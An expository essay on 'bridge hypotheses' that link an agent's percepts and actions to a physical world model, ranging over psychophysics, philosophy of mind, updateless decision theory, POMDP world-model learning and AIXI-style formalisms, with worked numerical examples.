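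The American psychologist S. S. Stevens asked people to rate their sensations directly with numbers. If one light seemed twice as bright as another, they gave it twice the number. According to RIT's *Stevens' Power Law*, after dozens of such experiments he proposed in 1957 that sensation is proportional to a power of the intensity, S = kIⁿ, where k is another constant and n depends on the sense. For brightness, n is often about one third. The table compares this law with Fechner's, using c = 2 and k = 1 and omitting the small correction Stevens's law needs near the threshold.

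| Intensity, in multiples of the threshold | Fechner: 2 log₁₀ I | Stevens: I^(1/3) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2.2 |
| 100 | 4 | 4.6 |
| 1,000 | 6 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 8 | 21.5 |

Each tenfold increase adds 2 to the sensation under Fechner's law and multiplies it by about 2.15 under Stevens's. The laws are hard to tell apart over the first two rows. The difference is clearer for other senses. The exponent n is about 1 for the apparent length of a line, so a line twice as long looks twice as long. It is about 3.5 for electric shock, so doubling the current makes the shock feel about 11 times as strong, which no logarithm can match.

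ASA Standards' *Stevens power law*, an entry in a list of acoustical terms, treats Fechner's law as superseded. But Stevens's evidence has a weakness, because the number a subject reports depends on both the sensation and how the subject uses numbers. If sensation grows as the logarithm of the stimulus, but people choose numbers that grow exponentially with sensation, the exponential undoes the logarithm and the numbers follow a power law exactly. Stevens measured a bridge from light to speech, and the numbers alone don't show how much of the curve comes from sensation.

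Neither law explains why a brain that responds to light should feel anything. Feigl argued that if experiences, which he called raw feels, are something over and above brain events, the laws linking the two are "nomological danglers", which support nothing else in science. He called them this because even the most complete future physics would not entail them, and because they connect events anyone can check with events only one person can, so the presence or absence of the experience would make no difference to public evidence. Feigl concluded that raw feels are identical with certain aspects of brain processes, and that we know the same events in two ways, by having them and by describing them. There is then no second set of events for a law to connect. Brain scans can't establish this identity, because someone who believes that experiences are separate from brain events but perfectly correlated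 with them expects exactly the same scans.

Chalmers (1995), in *Facing Up to the Problem of Consciousness*, accepts the additional laws. He argues that physics explains structure and function, and that we can conceive of any physical process going on without experience, so no physical account entails that experience occurs. He compares this to the nineteenth century, when Maxwell and others couldn't explain electromagnetism mechanically and added charge to the list of basic properties. Psychophysical laws would likewise add to physics without interfering with it. This answers Feigl's complaint that the laws don't follow from physics, because no fundamental law follows from anything more basic. It is a weaker response to the lack of public evidence. Chalmers concedes that we can't observe experience directly in experiments and that some speculation will always remain, and he relies on people's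 reports, their own experience and a preference for simple theories.

He proposes two principles that he regards as too high-level to be basic. Structural coherence means that the structure of experience matches the structure of awareness. By awareness he means information available for controlling behaviour. For example, the colours people see vary in hue, brightness and saturation, so the information they use to sort colours should vary in three matching ways.

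Organizational invariance is the principle that two systems with the same detailed functional organization have the same experiences, whatever they are made of. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers argues for it by imagining that surgeons replace a person's neurons one at a time with chips that do the same job. The person behaves the same throughout. If a silicon brain had no experience, the person's experience would have to either fade along the way or vanish with a single replacement. If it faded, the person would at some point see only a dim pink but sincerely report a vivid red, with nothing wrong with their reasoning. Chalmers finds both outcomes too implausible, though neither is a contradiction. The principle also assumes that each system has a definite functional organization, and philosophers have disputed whether even a rock has one.

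### Bridge laws and an agent's percepts

The robot with the camera needs a bridge because its theory of the room contains no pixel values, just as the equation pV = (2/3)NE contains no temperature. Part of the bridge can be a convention, since engineers can call a certain voltage "200". But whether this camera produces that voltage in bright light depends on its wiring, and the robot could be wrong about it. The robot needs less from its bridge than Nagel did, because he needed to derive the existing laws of thermodynamics and there are no laws of pixels to derive. A bridge that gives the probability of each percept in each physical state is enough for Bayes' rule.

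Multiple realizability also affects bridge hypotheses. The robot's "200" may be a charge in a capacitor today and a magnetized spot on a disk after a repair. A bridge hypothesis that mentions only capacitors will then fail, and one that lists every kind of memory takes more bits with each addition. It may take fewer bits to describe the percept by its role, as whatever state the robot's program treats as 200. That hypothesis would still work after a change of hardware, but the robot would also need a way to tell which physical systems run its program.

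Feigl's complaint about danglers doesn't apply to percepts in this sense, because they are functional states. An engineer can check with a probe whether the number 200 is in the robot's memory, and anyone who knows the circuit and the program can work out what the robot will do with it. Feigl and Chalmers could have agreed on the robot's design and its bridge hypotheses and still disagreed about whether such a machine could feel anything.

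## Whether an agent could do without bridge hypotheses

In *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, Bensinger argues that an agent in a purely physical world probably can't drop its bridge hypotheses, even once it understands itself well. Designers might hope that it could, because bridge hypotheses are awkward to represent and hard to weigh against physics. Feigl's account of the mind makes a similar simplification. He held that experiences simply are brain events, in which case no law has to connect the two.

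Bensinger argues that learning requires one process in the agent to produce updates and another to receive them. Without the receiving process, Cai, the agent that gets colours in groups of four, would see colours for ever and expect nothing. Without the producing process, it would have a fixed set of world models and no reason to prefer one of them. Percepts and hypotheses differ in type because percepts produce updates and hypotheses receive them, and Bensinger adds that an agent which confuses the two will make systematic errors when it reasons about its own reasoning. A percept can change a hypothesis only if the agent has some way to tell how the percept bears on it. If Cai had colours and hypotheses about tile worlds but no bridge between them, it would collect its data "only to throw it all away".

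This last step is the weakest, because two things can do different jobs and still have the same format. A Solomonoff predictor's only bridge rule is that the bit it receives should equal the bit a program printed. So the argument shows that every learner needs some rule for comparing percepts with predictions, but not that the rule has to be a separate or uncertain hypothesis. Bensinger himself allows that a single process might serve as both perception and expectation, though he doesn't know what it would look like.

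### Predicting percepts directly

One reader of Bensinger's first post denied that bridges are logically necessary. Suppose Cai writes its hypotheses as Python programs. It could write each one either with tiles and a bridge or as a bare rule for which colours come next, and the two versions would always make the same predictions. On this view, the hypothesis is whatever the program does, and the tiles are only a convenient format for minds like ours, which have a lot of machinery for picturing objects.

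Both of Cai's hypotheses have versions without tiles. A's version is the row of coloured patches, which alternates between CYYY and CYCM after the first group. If we run B's tile world past the fifth group, it gives CYYY, CMCM, CYYY and so on, so the program for B prints CYYM, CYYY and CYCM, and then alternates between CYYY and CMCM.

But removing the tiles changes the weights. A's program has to specify three groups and B's five. At a little over six bits per group, B's program is about 12.7 bits longer, so Cai would favour A by about 6,600 to 1. With tiles, on the invented figures, Cai favoured B by 16 to 1. An ideal Solomonoff predictor doesn't have to choose a format, because it runs programs of every kind and the shortest ones dominate. Any agent that people can build has to search some formats before others, and that choice will affect what it expects.

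The bare rules also get much longer once Cai can act, just as laws about patches did for the robot walking round its room. If Cai could paint its neighbours, the shortest program would probably keep track of nine tiles and include a line of code that turns their states into colours. That line is a bridge rule even if Cai doesn't label it as one, but without the label Cai can't easily revise that line alone when someone changes its sensors. An agent that predicts its percepts directly therefore does without a bridge rule only when the stream of percepts is simple. Otherwise, its code still contains an unlabelled one.

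A commenter on the follow-up post suggested the opposite kind of agent, one that knows only about the world and represents every perception as a change in its world model. When its camera delivered a 200, the robot would record only that the lamp was bright. This robot has a bridge axiom, and it doesn't keep the readings that could show the axiom to be wrong. Another commenter described a formalism that doesn't divide hypotheses into universe and bridge, because it starts from an innate model of reality that already contains the bridging rules. It then maps every hypothesis onto that model, so it still relies on a bridge and adds a second mapping.

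### Starting from the observer

A more radical approach is to deny that there is an outside world to link percepts to. The physicist Markus Müller, in *Law without law* (2020), starts with the observer, whereas other algorithmic theories start with a program for the whole world and then look for the observer in it. His single postulate is that universal induction determines the chances of what an observer sees next. In Solomonoff induction, M gives the beliefs of a predictor that doesn't know where its data come from, but Müller takes a quantity of this kind to give the real chances.

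*Algorithmic idealism* (Müller, 2024) describes a simple version called the bit model. An observer at a given moment is a string of bits, x, which Müller calls a self state. The next self state is x followed by a 0 or a 1, and M gives the chance of each. M depends on the programming language, so Müller counts something as a prediction of the theory only if it holds for every universal language.

He uses a theorem to explain why such an observer would seem to live in a world. Let μ be a computable process that produces bits with certain probabilities, and let K(μ) be its description length. There is a probability of at least 2^−K(μ) that the probabilities given by M converge to those given by μ as the string grows. This lower bound is 1 in 1,024 for a process with a 10-bit description and about one in a million for a 20-bit description. When the probabilities converge, the observer can treat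 itself as part of the computation that generates μ. This computation has simple laws and represents many things besides the observer, and it plays the role of the external world.

Müller wants the theory to answer questions that physics seems to leave open. In his main example, a dying patient has paid a company to scan their brain and simulate it, and asks whether they will really wake up in the simulation. A full list of the physical facts, including the brain now and the computer running later, doesn't settle this. He treats Boltzmann brains, which form by chance from the random motion of matter, similarly. In his view, an observer is the pattern shared by all its copies, whether on a planet or in a random fluctuation, rather than any one copy, and it should expect ordinary life to go on however many Boltzmann brains there are.

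Applying the theory to a physical object requires a bridge again, because someone has to say which string the object carries. Müller does this for the Earth by imagining the layer within a kilometre of sea level divided into cubes a billionth of a metre wide, with a couple of bits stored about the material in each. He regards the choice of encoding as arbitrary, since any encoding that captures enough data should lead to nearly the same predictions. This is a claim about bridge rules, which he supports with a plausibility argument. The emergent external world also needs a bridge. If the computation runs on a Turing machine, an idealised computer that reads and writes on tapes, the self state is on the output tape and the rest of the world is on the others.

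The foundations of Müller's theory include no bridge hypothesis, but an engineer would have to add one to build a robot based on it. Müller points out that an observer usually won't know its whole self state, so it can't apply the method of induction to itself directly. A robot would have to infer the rest, perhaps from hypotheses about its own hardware. The proofs also cover only the bit model, in which every self state contains all the earlier ones, so an observer never forgets anything. Müller considers this unrealistic and is working on a version that allows forgetting.

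### Full self-knowledge

One might also think that an agent will stop needing bridge hypotheses as it learns. Accurate beliefs should match the world, and the world doesn't contain percepts as a separate kind of thing. Once the robot knows that its "200" is a certain pattern of charge, it seems to have nothing left to link to the physical world.

Bensinger replies that two models can refer to the same thing and both be useful. The sciences of the mind have weakened the belief that mind and matter are separate, but people still describe each other in terms of beliefs and wishes. The robot's two descriptions also come from different sources, since it gets the 200 directly from its camera but needs a probe or a calculation to find the pattern of charge. To use the probe as evidence about its percepts, the robot has to store the claim that the pattern and the percept are identical. This claim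 is a bridge hypothesis with a probability close to one, though a repair could still make it false.

The usefulness of two descriptions doesn't show that an agent needs both. A stronger reason to think it does is that no agent can hold a complete model of itself. Learning more about its hardware makes the robot more confident in its bridge hypothesis, but doesn't remove the need for one.

### Choosing a policy instead of updating

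Bensinger names only one candidate for avoiding the problem, updateless decision theory (UDT), which Jim Babcock, Vladimir Slepnev and Wei Dai had brought up. He admits that he doesn't understand it well enough to judge. An ordinary agent receives a percept, revises its probabilities and picks an action. An updateless agent instead keeps its original probabilities and uses them to compare policies, each of which lists an action for every percept the agent might receive. It picks the policy with the highest expected value and, when a percept arrives, looks up the action.

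Suppose the robot's goal is for the lamp to end up on, and it can flip the switch or leave it alone. The lamp is equally likely to start on or off. The camera is normal with probability 0.8 and reversed with probability 0.2, and there is no noise. The table shows what happens if the robot flips the switch only after a low reading.

| Lamp at the start | Camera | Probability | Reading | Lamp at the end |
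|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | normal | 0.4 | high | on |
| off | normal | 0.4 | low | on |
| on | reversed | 0.1 | low | off |
| off | reversed | 0.1 | high | off |

This policy succeeds with probability 0.8. Flipping only after a high reading succeeds with probability 0.2, and always flipping and never flipping each succeed with probability 0.5. After a low reading, an agent that did update would be 80 percent sure that the lamp was off, and would make the same choice.

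The updateless robot never revised a hypothesis, so Bensinger's claim that learning requires updating something doesn't apply to it. But the table has a column for the camera, and each possible world includes a rule for which reading the robot gets and another for what happens to the switch when the robot decides to flip it. In UDT, the bridge is therefore part of the worlds that the agent weighs in advance instead of a belief that it revises.

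In this example, the robot's reading and decision were already marked in each world, but a world made of moving particles has no such marks. According to a commenter on LessWrong, the original UDT treats an action as the claim that a certain source code implements a certain policy. The agent can then ask what would follow in each world if the claim were true. Any part of the world that runs the code would follow the policy. This turns much of the bridge into a question of logic, but the agent still needs a rule for which particles run the code, and that rule is itself a bridge hypothesis. Infra-Bayesian physicalism offers one candidate for the rule.

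The commenter was replying to Caspar Oesterheld under his post *Naturalized induction – a challenge for evidential and causal decision theory*. In one of Oesterheld's examples, the right choice depends on which agents count as instances of you. There are two possible worlds, each with an agent in a room with a button. Pressing the button gains one unit of value in world 1 and loses 50 in world 2. You know that the agent in world 1 is an instance of you. If the similar agent in world 2 is not an instance of you, your existence rules out world 2, and you should press. If it is, and the worlds are equally likely, pressing has an expected value of −24.5.

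To avoid having to decide, Oesterheld adds a fictional, non-physical copy of the agent to every world model and has the agent assume that it is this copy. The agent then exists in every modeled world and only has to estimate how its choice correlates with physical events. In the example, it never presses the button, even if world 2 obviously contains no instance of it. Oesterheld wasn't sure what to make of this, and conceded that the method could be seen as a very wrong bridge hypothesis that maps the agent to a fiction. Estimating the correlations also requires assumptions about which physical events go with the agent's decisions, so the agent still needs a weaker kind of bridge hypothesis.

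The method suits evidential decision theory, which judges an action by what it is evidence for. Causal decision theory judges an action by its effects, and a non-physical copy's actions have none, so every action would look equally good. Oesterheld thought a causal theory could use the method only by redefining causation so that the copy "logically causes" what the physical agents do. In the comments on LessWrong, he said nobody had fully specified UDT, as he understood it, because it relied on an unspecified module for mathematical intuition. He thought his own variant would be easy to specify, "assuming a solution to naturalized induction". He had proposed the variant as a way around that problem, so this assumption removes much of its advantage.

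### Identifying the agent by its behaviour

An agent could also locate itself by its behavior. *A behaviorist approach to building phenomenological bridges* (Treutlein, 2017) links to a post from that October in which Oesterheld took up this approach. In his post on the two decision theories, Oesterheld had considered a version in which a physical process runs a program to the extent that the process's results correlate with the program's output. He found it inappropriate as a solution. Insertion sort puts a list in order by slotting in one item at a time, while merge sort splits the list, sorts the halves and combines them. Both turn 3, 1, 2 into 1, 2, 3, but he thought their "subjective experiences" would be very different.

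How much this objection matters depends on what the agent uses the bridge for. Suppose both agents with buttons live in the same world, and the other one presses exactly when you do. Pressing then loses 49 units in total, whatever goes on inside the other agent, so you only need to know its behaviour. But knowing an agent's behaviour isn't enough to predict its percepts. Merge sort usually needs extra working memory and insertion sort hardly any, so a robot that senses its own memory use would get different percepts from running each.

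Behaviour also has to be defined in physical terms. A robot moves its arm, warms the air and draws current, and somebody has to specify which of these counts as its output and which movement means "press". That specification maps decisions to physical effects, so the behaviourist approach still needs a bridge, now at the machine's outputs instead of inside it.

Oesterheld also doubted the search itself. He suspected that claims about whether a physical process runs a given algorithm can't be objectively true or false, since there seems to be no way to test them. A commenter replied that the existence of agents then wouldn't be objective, so no decision theory could be objectively correct either. Oesterheld largely accepted this, and suggested that decision theories might be like priors or goals, which also lack an ultimate justification. His doubt applies less to the part of a bridge that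 concerns sensors, because the robot can test whether its camera is reversed by pointing it at a bright lamp, even though it may have no test for whether a distant machine is an instance of it.

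## How bridge hypotheses can be represented and learned

A robot can use a bright lamp to test its camera only if it already knows the lamp is bright. If it is unsure of both the lamp and the camera, it has to learn the physics and the bridge together. Let s be a state of the world. A transition law T(s′|s) gives the probability that the world goes from s to s′ in one step, and a bridge b(o|s) gives the probability of the percept o in state s. For Cai, s is the shades of nine tiles, T is the rule by which tiles change shade, and b is the table that maps the shades of four of the tiles to the colours Cai perceives.

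An agent that acts also needs a bridge from its decisions to the physical world. This bridge, c(u|d,s), is the probability that decision d has physical effect u in state s. The law then becomes T(s′|s,u), since the next state depends on what the motor does. Connecting the motor backwards changes c but not T.

The agent starts with a prior P(T,b) over pairs, where T includes the probabilities of the starting states. If we leave actions out, Bayes' rule gives this posterior after the percepts o₁ to oₙ:

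P(T,b | o₁…oₙ) ∝ P(T,b) × Σ P(s₁…sₙ | T) × b(o₁|s₁) × … × b(oₙ|sₙ)

∝ means the agent rescales the results to sum to one. Σ runs over every history of states the world could have gone through. The number of histories soon becomes enormous, so programs instead keep a running belief Q(s) for each pair. At every step they move Q forward with T, multiply the probability of each state by b(o|s) and add up the results. The total is the new percept's probability under that pair, so they multiply the pair's weight by it and then rescale Q.

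Engineers call T the transition model and b the observation model of a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). They usually include c in T, so that T refers directly to the agent's decisions.

Here is an example of an update with invented numbers. A room stays at either 20 or 22 degrees, with equal probability. The robot's thermometer is accurate with probability 0.8 and otherwise reads 2 degrees high.

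| Room | Thermometer | Prior | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | accurate | 0.4 | 20 |
| 22 | accurate | 0.4 | 22 |
| 20 | 2 degrees high | 0.1 | 22 |
| 22 | 2 degrees high | 0.1 | 24 |

The thermometer reads 22, which leaves only the two middle rows. The robot is now 80 percent sure that the room is at 22 degrees, and it is still 80 percent confident in the thermometer. Reading the thermometer again changes nothing, because both rows predict another 22.

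The robot also has a strip that is blue below 21 degrees and green above, and that shows the right colour 95 percent of the time. The strip is now blue, which has a probability of 0.05 if the room is at 22 and 0.95 if it is at 20, so the weights of the two rows become 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02 and 0.1 × 0.95 = 0.095. The probability that the thermometer reads high rises from 20 to about 83 percent, and the probability that the room is at 22 falls from 80 to about 17 percent. The strip is useful because its errors are independent of the thermometer's, whereas a second thermometer with the same fault would have read 22 in either case.

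### Two programs, one program or a few parameters

In *Learning POMDP World Models from Observations with Language-Model Priors* (2026), Six, Panse and colleagues have a large language model write T and b as separate programs. Their system, Pinductor, starts with ten recorded runs of a small game, for example one in which a character explores a grid of rooms and sees only part of it. The recordings contain actions, observations and rewards, but not the hidden state. The language model proposes code, and a second program simulates many possible hidden states, predicts an observation from each and compares it with the recorded one. The larger the mismatch, the more the code's score drops. The language model then receives the score and a list of failures, and rewrites the code.

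Pinductor did about as well as an earlier method that had access to the hidden states during training, and it was competitive with DreamerV3, a standard learning system that had played 330 times as many episodes. This is good evidence that a machine can learn T and b together from observations alone. But Six and colleagues told the system what a state consists of, such as the character's position and the object it carries, and the results got worse when they withheld information about what things in the game meant. Their score measures only how well the code fits the recordings, without a penalty for length. The language model's biases take the place of a prior, and nobody chose how much complexity in the bridge counts against a hypothesis compared with complexity in the physics.

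A single undivided program needs no such exchange rate. *Learning in POMDPs with Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2018) merges the two models, T and b, into one function, D, which gives the probability of the next state and the percept together. This is more general because the percept can also depend on the previous state, but D is much larger if the agent stores it as a table. With ten states, ten percepts and no actions, T and b have 100 entries each and D has 1,000. A new camera would change entries throughout D, but if the tables were separate, it would change only b.

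Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, also include the agent's actions in the undivided program. Each hypothesis of their Joint AIXI predicts the whole history of actions and percepts, so the same rules can govern the agent and its surroundings. They prove that this approach can fail even in a very simple world where every percept copies the action just taken, as in one of Alice's four hypotheses about Everett. For some sequences of actions, the predictor never becomes permanently confident that the next percept will be a copy.

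Rescaling the predictions to sum to one at each step fixes this for deterministic worlds. An adversary would also have to pick the sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether Joint AIXI would ever choose such actions itself. According to *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), they meant Joint AIXI to illustrate what can go wrong, not to offer a good solution.

The simplest representation fixes the form of the bridge and leaves a few numbers to be learned, such as the thermometer's error, which might be 0 or 2 degrees. *Bayesian Reinforcement Learning* (2016), a survey, describes a more flexible version called the Bayes-adaptive POMDP, which in effect keeps a count for each combination of state and percept. If the robot has counted eight high readings and two low ones from a bright room, it gives a high reading there a probability of 0.8, and one more low reading lowers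 this to 8/11, or 0.73. Since the robot can't be certain the room was bright, it doesn't know which count to raise. The model therefore treats the counts as part of the hidden state, and the robot has beliefs about the room and the counts together.

A table of counts can represent any constant bridge between the listed states and percepts, but it learns slowly, because readings at a brightness of 50 don't change its predictions for a brightness of 51. The robot can learn a single number, like the thermometer's error, from a few readings. But if it can adjust only that number, it will never discover that a sensor is wired backwards.

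### A new camera

So far the bridge has stayed the same. Suppose the robot's camera outputs twice the brightness, so a lamp with a brightness of 100 gives a reading of 200. After 1,000 readings, a technician replaces it with a camera that outputs the brightness itself, and the lamp now gives a reading of 100.

A robot with a fixed bridge concludes that the lamp has faded to 50. Its readings for the window and the light on its charger have also halved, so it concludes that the sky darkened and the charger failed at the same moment. If its job is to keep the lamp at 100, it will turn the lamp up to 200.

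A revisable bridge doesn't help if the robot assumes the factor is constant. Even if somebody told it the true brightness every time, after 1,000 readings from each camera the average factor would be 1.5, which is wrong for both. The robot needs hypotheses in which the factor changes. One way to get them is to make the factor part of the state s and let T change it occasionally. This also models the physics more accurately, since the camera is an object in the room. The bridge then only has to link the numbers in the robot's memory to its percepts.

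Suppose such a robot assigns a probability of 1 in 1,000 to a change of camera and 1 in 100 to the lamp fading to half its brightness. When the lamp's reading drops to 100, a faded lamp is ten times as likely as a new camera, so the robot at first makes the same mistake as the other robot. It then looks at the window and finds that reading halved too. A new camera would explain both readings, but if the lamp faded, the sky must have independently darkened by half, which we can give a probability of 1 in 50. The odds are now five to one in favour of a new camera. The robot then checks the charger's light, whose reading has also halved. If that light had a 1 in 100 chance of fading, the odds rise to 500 to one, and the robot can conclude that the lamp did not fade.

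If the new camera is in colour and the old one was black and white, b has no entries for the new percepts. The designers could define b over strings of bits, since that is what any digital camera outputs, but the robot would still need some prior for what unfamiliar strings mean.

### When percepts stop

Hardware can also stop producing percepts. Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016), in *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, describe two ways to represent this. One is to let the probabilities of the percepts add up to less than one. If a high reading has a probability of 0.76 and a low one 0.19, there is a 5 percent chance that no percept comes. The other is to add a "death percept" that has the missing 5 percent probability and repeats forever once it occurs. They prove that the two are equivalent for an agent that maximises reward, as long as the death percept has a reward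 of zero.

Because of this zero, subtracting a constant from every reward can change what an agent does, although it normally makes no difference. If all rewards lie between 0 and 1, an agent that knows its environment avoids certain death. If we subtract 1 from every reward, the rewards lie between −1 and 0, death becomes the best outcome available, and the same agent seeks it.

An agent also has trouble learning its risk of death, because it updates only on the percepts it receives. Suppose the robot thinks it is equally likely to be in a safe room or in one where it has a 10 percent chance each day of shutting down for good. The chance of surviving 20 days in the dangerous room is 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so a robot still running after 20 days lowers its probability of being there from 50 to 11 percent, even if that is where it is. Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of its risk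 of death, on the history it actually lives through, goes to zero whatever the true risk is. AIXI may still expect to die if it does something it has never done.

If T and b are separate, designers could add "none" to the list of percepts and set b(none|s) to 1 for every state in which the robot's memory isn't running. The robot could then learn about the risks it faces not only from its own survival but also from physics, for instance by watching what a magnet does to an identical machine.

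Unlike a death percept that repeats forever, this version also covers temporary interruptions. While the robot is switched off, T keeps changing the state of the room. When the robot restarts and finds a dark room and a colder charger, it can infer that hours have passed, although it never received "none" as data.

### Interfaces an agent can adjust

What a sensor reveals often depends on how the agent uses it. The robot could have tested its thermometer in ice water, for example. *Prediction and Empowerment* (Csaky, 2026) models this by splitting each "bridge interface", for sensing or for acting, into two sets of settings. The agent controls one set, such as where a camera points or how a hand grips, and the world determines the other, such as whether something blocks the view or how slippery an object is. Each percept is a function of the state and both sets of sensing settings.

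In Csaky's model, bridges are physical channels, and the agent is uncertain about a hidden variable Z, which contains the world's starting state, any unknown laws and all future random events. Z and the agent's policy together determine everything else. A bridge hypothesis fits into this model if we count the unknown wiring of the sensors as part of Z. The model assumes finitely many states and steps. Some results also assume that the interfaces are refinable, meaning that some series of actions and settings would reveal Z to any desired precision.

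Csaky's main separation result is that an agent can have either knowledge or control without any of the other. Csaky measures control by "empowerment", which in a deterministic world is the base-2 logarithm of the number of outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot that sees four lamps it can't touch may know all four bits, one for each lamp, and have zero empowerment. A robot that can set eight switches but can't see the lamps has eight bits of empowerment and may know nothing about the lamps. An agent can also predict something perfectly by overwriting it, without learning what it was before. These examples work with any number of bits, so even a high score for control doesn't guarantee any knowledge. The result isn't surprising, but it matters to anyone who plans to reward an agent for control or prediction alone.

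Csaky also proposes an algorithm, Bridge-Gap Pursuit, that rewards an agent for reducing what it can't yet observe or control about the facts that matter for its task. In one test, the agent has to reach a place where its sensor works before it can learn a four-bit answer. No first move gives any information, so an agent that looks only one step ahead for information has no reason to prefer the right move. That agent succeeded 6.2 percent of the time, about as often as it would by guessing among the 16 possible answers, while Bridge-Gap Pursuit always succeeded.

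The four tests used tiny worlds, each built around a known weakness of a rival method, and the agents had exact models of them. The tests therefore don't show that an agent could learn its interfaces from data. The designers also still have to decide which facts matter. Csaky calls the paper a working draft and discloses that a language model helped propose the theorems and draft the proofs. The separation result is the safest part because its proof consists of three short examples that readers can check.

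### Scoring an agent inside its world

All these models specify in advance where percepts enter the agent and where its actions leave it. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, asks how to state the problem of naturalized induction without specifying these points, when the agent has to use its data to infer a universe that computes the agent.

Soares starts from Solomonoff's version, which specifies the environments, how to score an agent in each one and how much weight each one gets. The environments are the programs of Solomonoff induction, with the same weights. Before each bit, the agent gives a probability p that the bit will be 1, then scores log p if it is 1 and log(1 − p) if it is 0. In base 2, an agent that gives p = 0.9 scores −0.15 when the bit is 1 and −3.32 when it is 0. The sum of these scores is S_M(A), the score of agent A in environment M.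 The agent's overall score is the weighted sum over all environments, Σ 2^−⟨M⟩ × S_M(A), where ⟨M⟩ is the length of M in bits.

For an agent inside its world, Soares could not fill in any of the three parts. Most programs don't contain the agent, and scoring it on those would be strange, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of what it means for a program to embed an algorithm. The list of environments must also include the real world, whose physics may differ from today's theories. It isn't clear how to score an agent that builds itself new sensors or makes its surroundings easier to predict. The weights would have to favour simple "possible realities", and simplicity may be difficult to define for those. The bridge is missing because, without a definition of embedding, a world has a T but no b or c to specify which of its events are the agent's percepts and decisions.

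The agent is also smaller than the world it has to model. Suppose it considers only programs that run for at most t steps between percepts. Running them all takes the agent more than t steps, so any program that simulates a world containing the agent must also take more than t steps. The agent therefore considers no world that contains it, and gives its own existence a probability of zero.

Soares's Heating Up game shows that an agent's thinking can have physical effects of its own. A box contains ten prizes. The agent can take one, or do a very long calculation to crack the box open and take them all, but the box has a thermometer and destroys the prizes if the agent gets too hot. The bridge c leaves out the effects of thinking because it covers only what a decision does once the agent has made it. Hutter's framework for agents like AIXI can't represent this game because its environments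 respond only to the agent's actions.

Ten years later, Wyeth and Hutter reviewed the results of such attempts. They weren't convinced that Orseau and Ring's model, in its most extreme form, is a useful theory of intelligence, because it makes so few assumptions. They preferred reflective AIXI, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute had also published in 2015. Its hypotheses can use an idealised device called a reflective oracle, which makes the agent no harder to compute than the worlds it considers, so it can consider a world that contains itself. The theory still assumes unlimited computing power and doesn't explain how a robot with a small memory should represent a world larger than itself.

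## Why percepts alone do not fix the physics or the bridge

An agent can receive percepts for ever, with unlimited computing power, and still be unable to tell certain joint hypotheses apart. The proof takes a few lines. Start with any law T and bridge b, and rename the world's states one for one, so that f(s) is the new name of s. Then define a second pair:

T′(f(s′) | f(s)) = T(s′ | s)

b′(o | f(s)) = b(o | s)

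We give f(s) the same starting probability as s. Every history s₁…sₙ in the first world then has a partner f(s₁)…f(sₙ) in the second. The partner is equally probable, because each of its steps is, and it yields each percept with the same probability. The probability of a series of percepts is a sum over histories, and the sums for the two worlds have the same terms. Both pairs therefore give every series of percepts the same probability, so Bayes' rule never changes the odds between them. Adding actions doesn't change this, because we can rename the states in c, the bridge from decisions to physical effects, in the same way.

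Statisticians call a pair of T and b without actions a hidden Markov model. In *On the Computational Complexity of Hidden Markov Model Identification*, Zubia and Jansen (2026) call two such models output equivalent if they give every series of observations the same probability. They point out that renaming a model's hidden states or adding dummy ones can produce an equivalent model.

Suppose an agent like Cai, but with one colour at a time, has received C M Y C M Y. Here are three explanations:

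| | Law | Bridge |
|---|---|---|
| Plain cycle | 1 → 2 → 3 → 1 | 1 gives C, 2 gives M, 3 gives Y |
| Renamed cycle | 1 → 3 → 2 → 1 | 1 gives C, 3 gives M, 2 gives Y |
| Bare clock | 0 → 1 → 2 → 3 → 4 → … | divide by 3: remainder 0 gives C, 1 gives M, 2 gives Y |

They all predict C next and agree on every later colour. The renamed cycle is the plain cycle with the names 2 and 3 swapped. The clock only counts, and its bridge contains the whole pattern. With a suitable bridge, the same clock would fit any series of colours.

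Some laws still fit the colours poorly under every bridge. If the world had only one state, b would have to give each colour a fixed chance at every step. The best choice is one third each, which gives these six colours a probability of 1/729, compared with 1 for the plain cycle started in state 1. The colours are therefore good evidence that something repeats every three steps, but they aren't enough to determine whether it is the world or the way the agent reads the world.

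### Renaming and real disagreement

The plain and renamed cycles describe the same world in different words. The clock describes a different world, because no one-to-one renaming turns three states into infinitely many. In the plain cycle, the world returns to the same state every three steps, while in the clock it never returns to an earlier state. The two disagree about something the agent hasn't observed, but a new sensor might settle which is right. If the plain cycle is a complete description of the world, the sensor's readings must repeat every three steps, apart from noise. If the clock is right, they could fall a little at every step, like the charge of a battery.

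Renaming the states is harmless only if we also rename them in everything else that refers to them. Suppose designers tell a robot to keep the world in state 2, and the robot learns the renamed cycle without translating the instruction. Its predictions are perfect, but it aims for the wrong state.

The mathematics alone can't always show whether two hypotheses really disagree. For example, two hypotheses might differ over whether a lamp in a locked cupboard is on or off. If "on" and "off" are just labels for two hidden states, swapping them changes nothing. But if "on" means what it means for every other lamp, the hypotheses disagree about whether the lamp draws current, which somebody could check by reading the electricity meter.

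### Duhem, Quine and Newman

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that an experiment in physics never tests a hypothesis in isolation. In 1850, Léon Foucault had found that light travels more slowly in water than in air, although Newton's theory that light consists of particles implied the opposite. Duhem pointed out that the result counted against the particle theory combined with the other assumptions behind the prediction, so a physicist could keep the theory and give up one of those assumptions. In 1951 the philosopher W. V. Quine extended this argument to all of our beliefs, including logic and mathematics. When a percept surprises the agent, it can likewise revise either the physical law or the bridge, as in Cai's Hypotheses A and B. Duhem trusted physicists' good sense to choose between such revisions, but an agent has to rely on its prior.

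Duhem was concerned with predictions that fail, but the plain cycle and the clock always make the same predictions about the colours. In 1928 the English mathematician Max Newman raised an objection closer to this case. Bertrand Russell had argued the year before, in *The Analysis of Matter*, that perception reveals only the structure of the physical world. We know that things stand in relations that match the pattern of our percepts, but not what the things or the relations are like. Newman replied that this tells us little more than how many things there are. For example, the pairs shoe–teapot, teapot–Moon and Moon–shoe make up a relation under which the three objects form a cycle, just like states 1, 2 and 3. Any three objects can be paired this way. Russell admitted in a letter that Newman was right.

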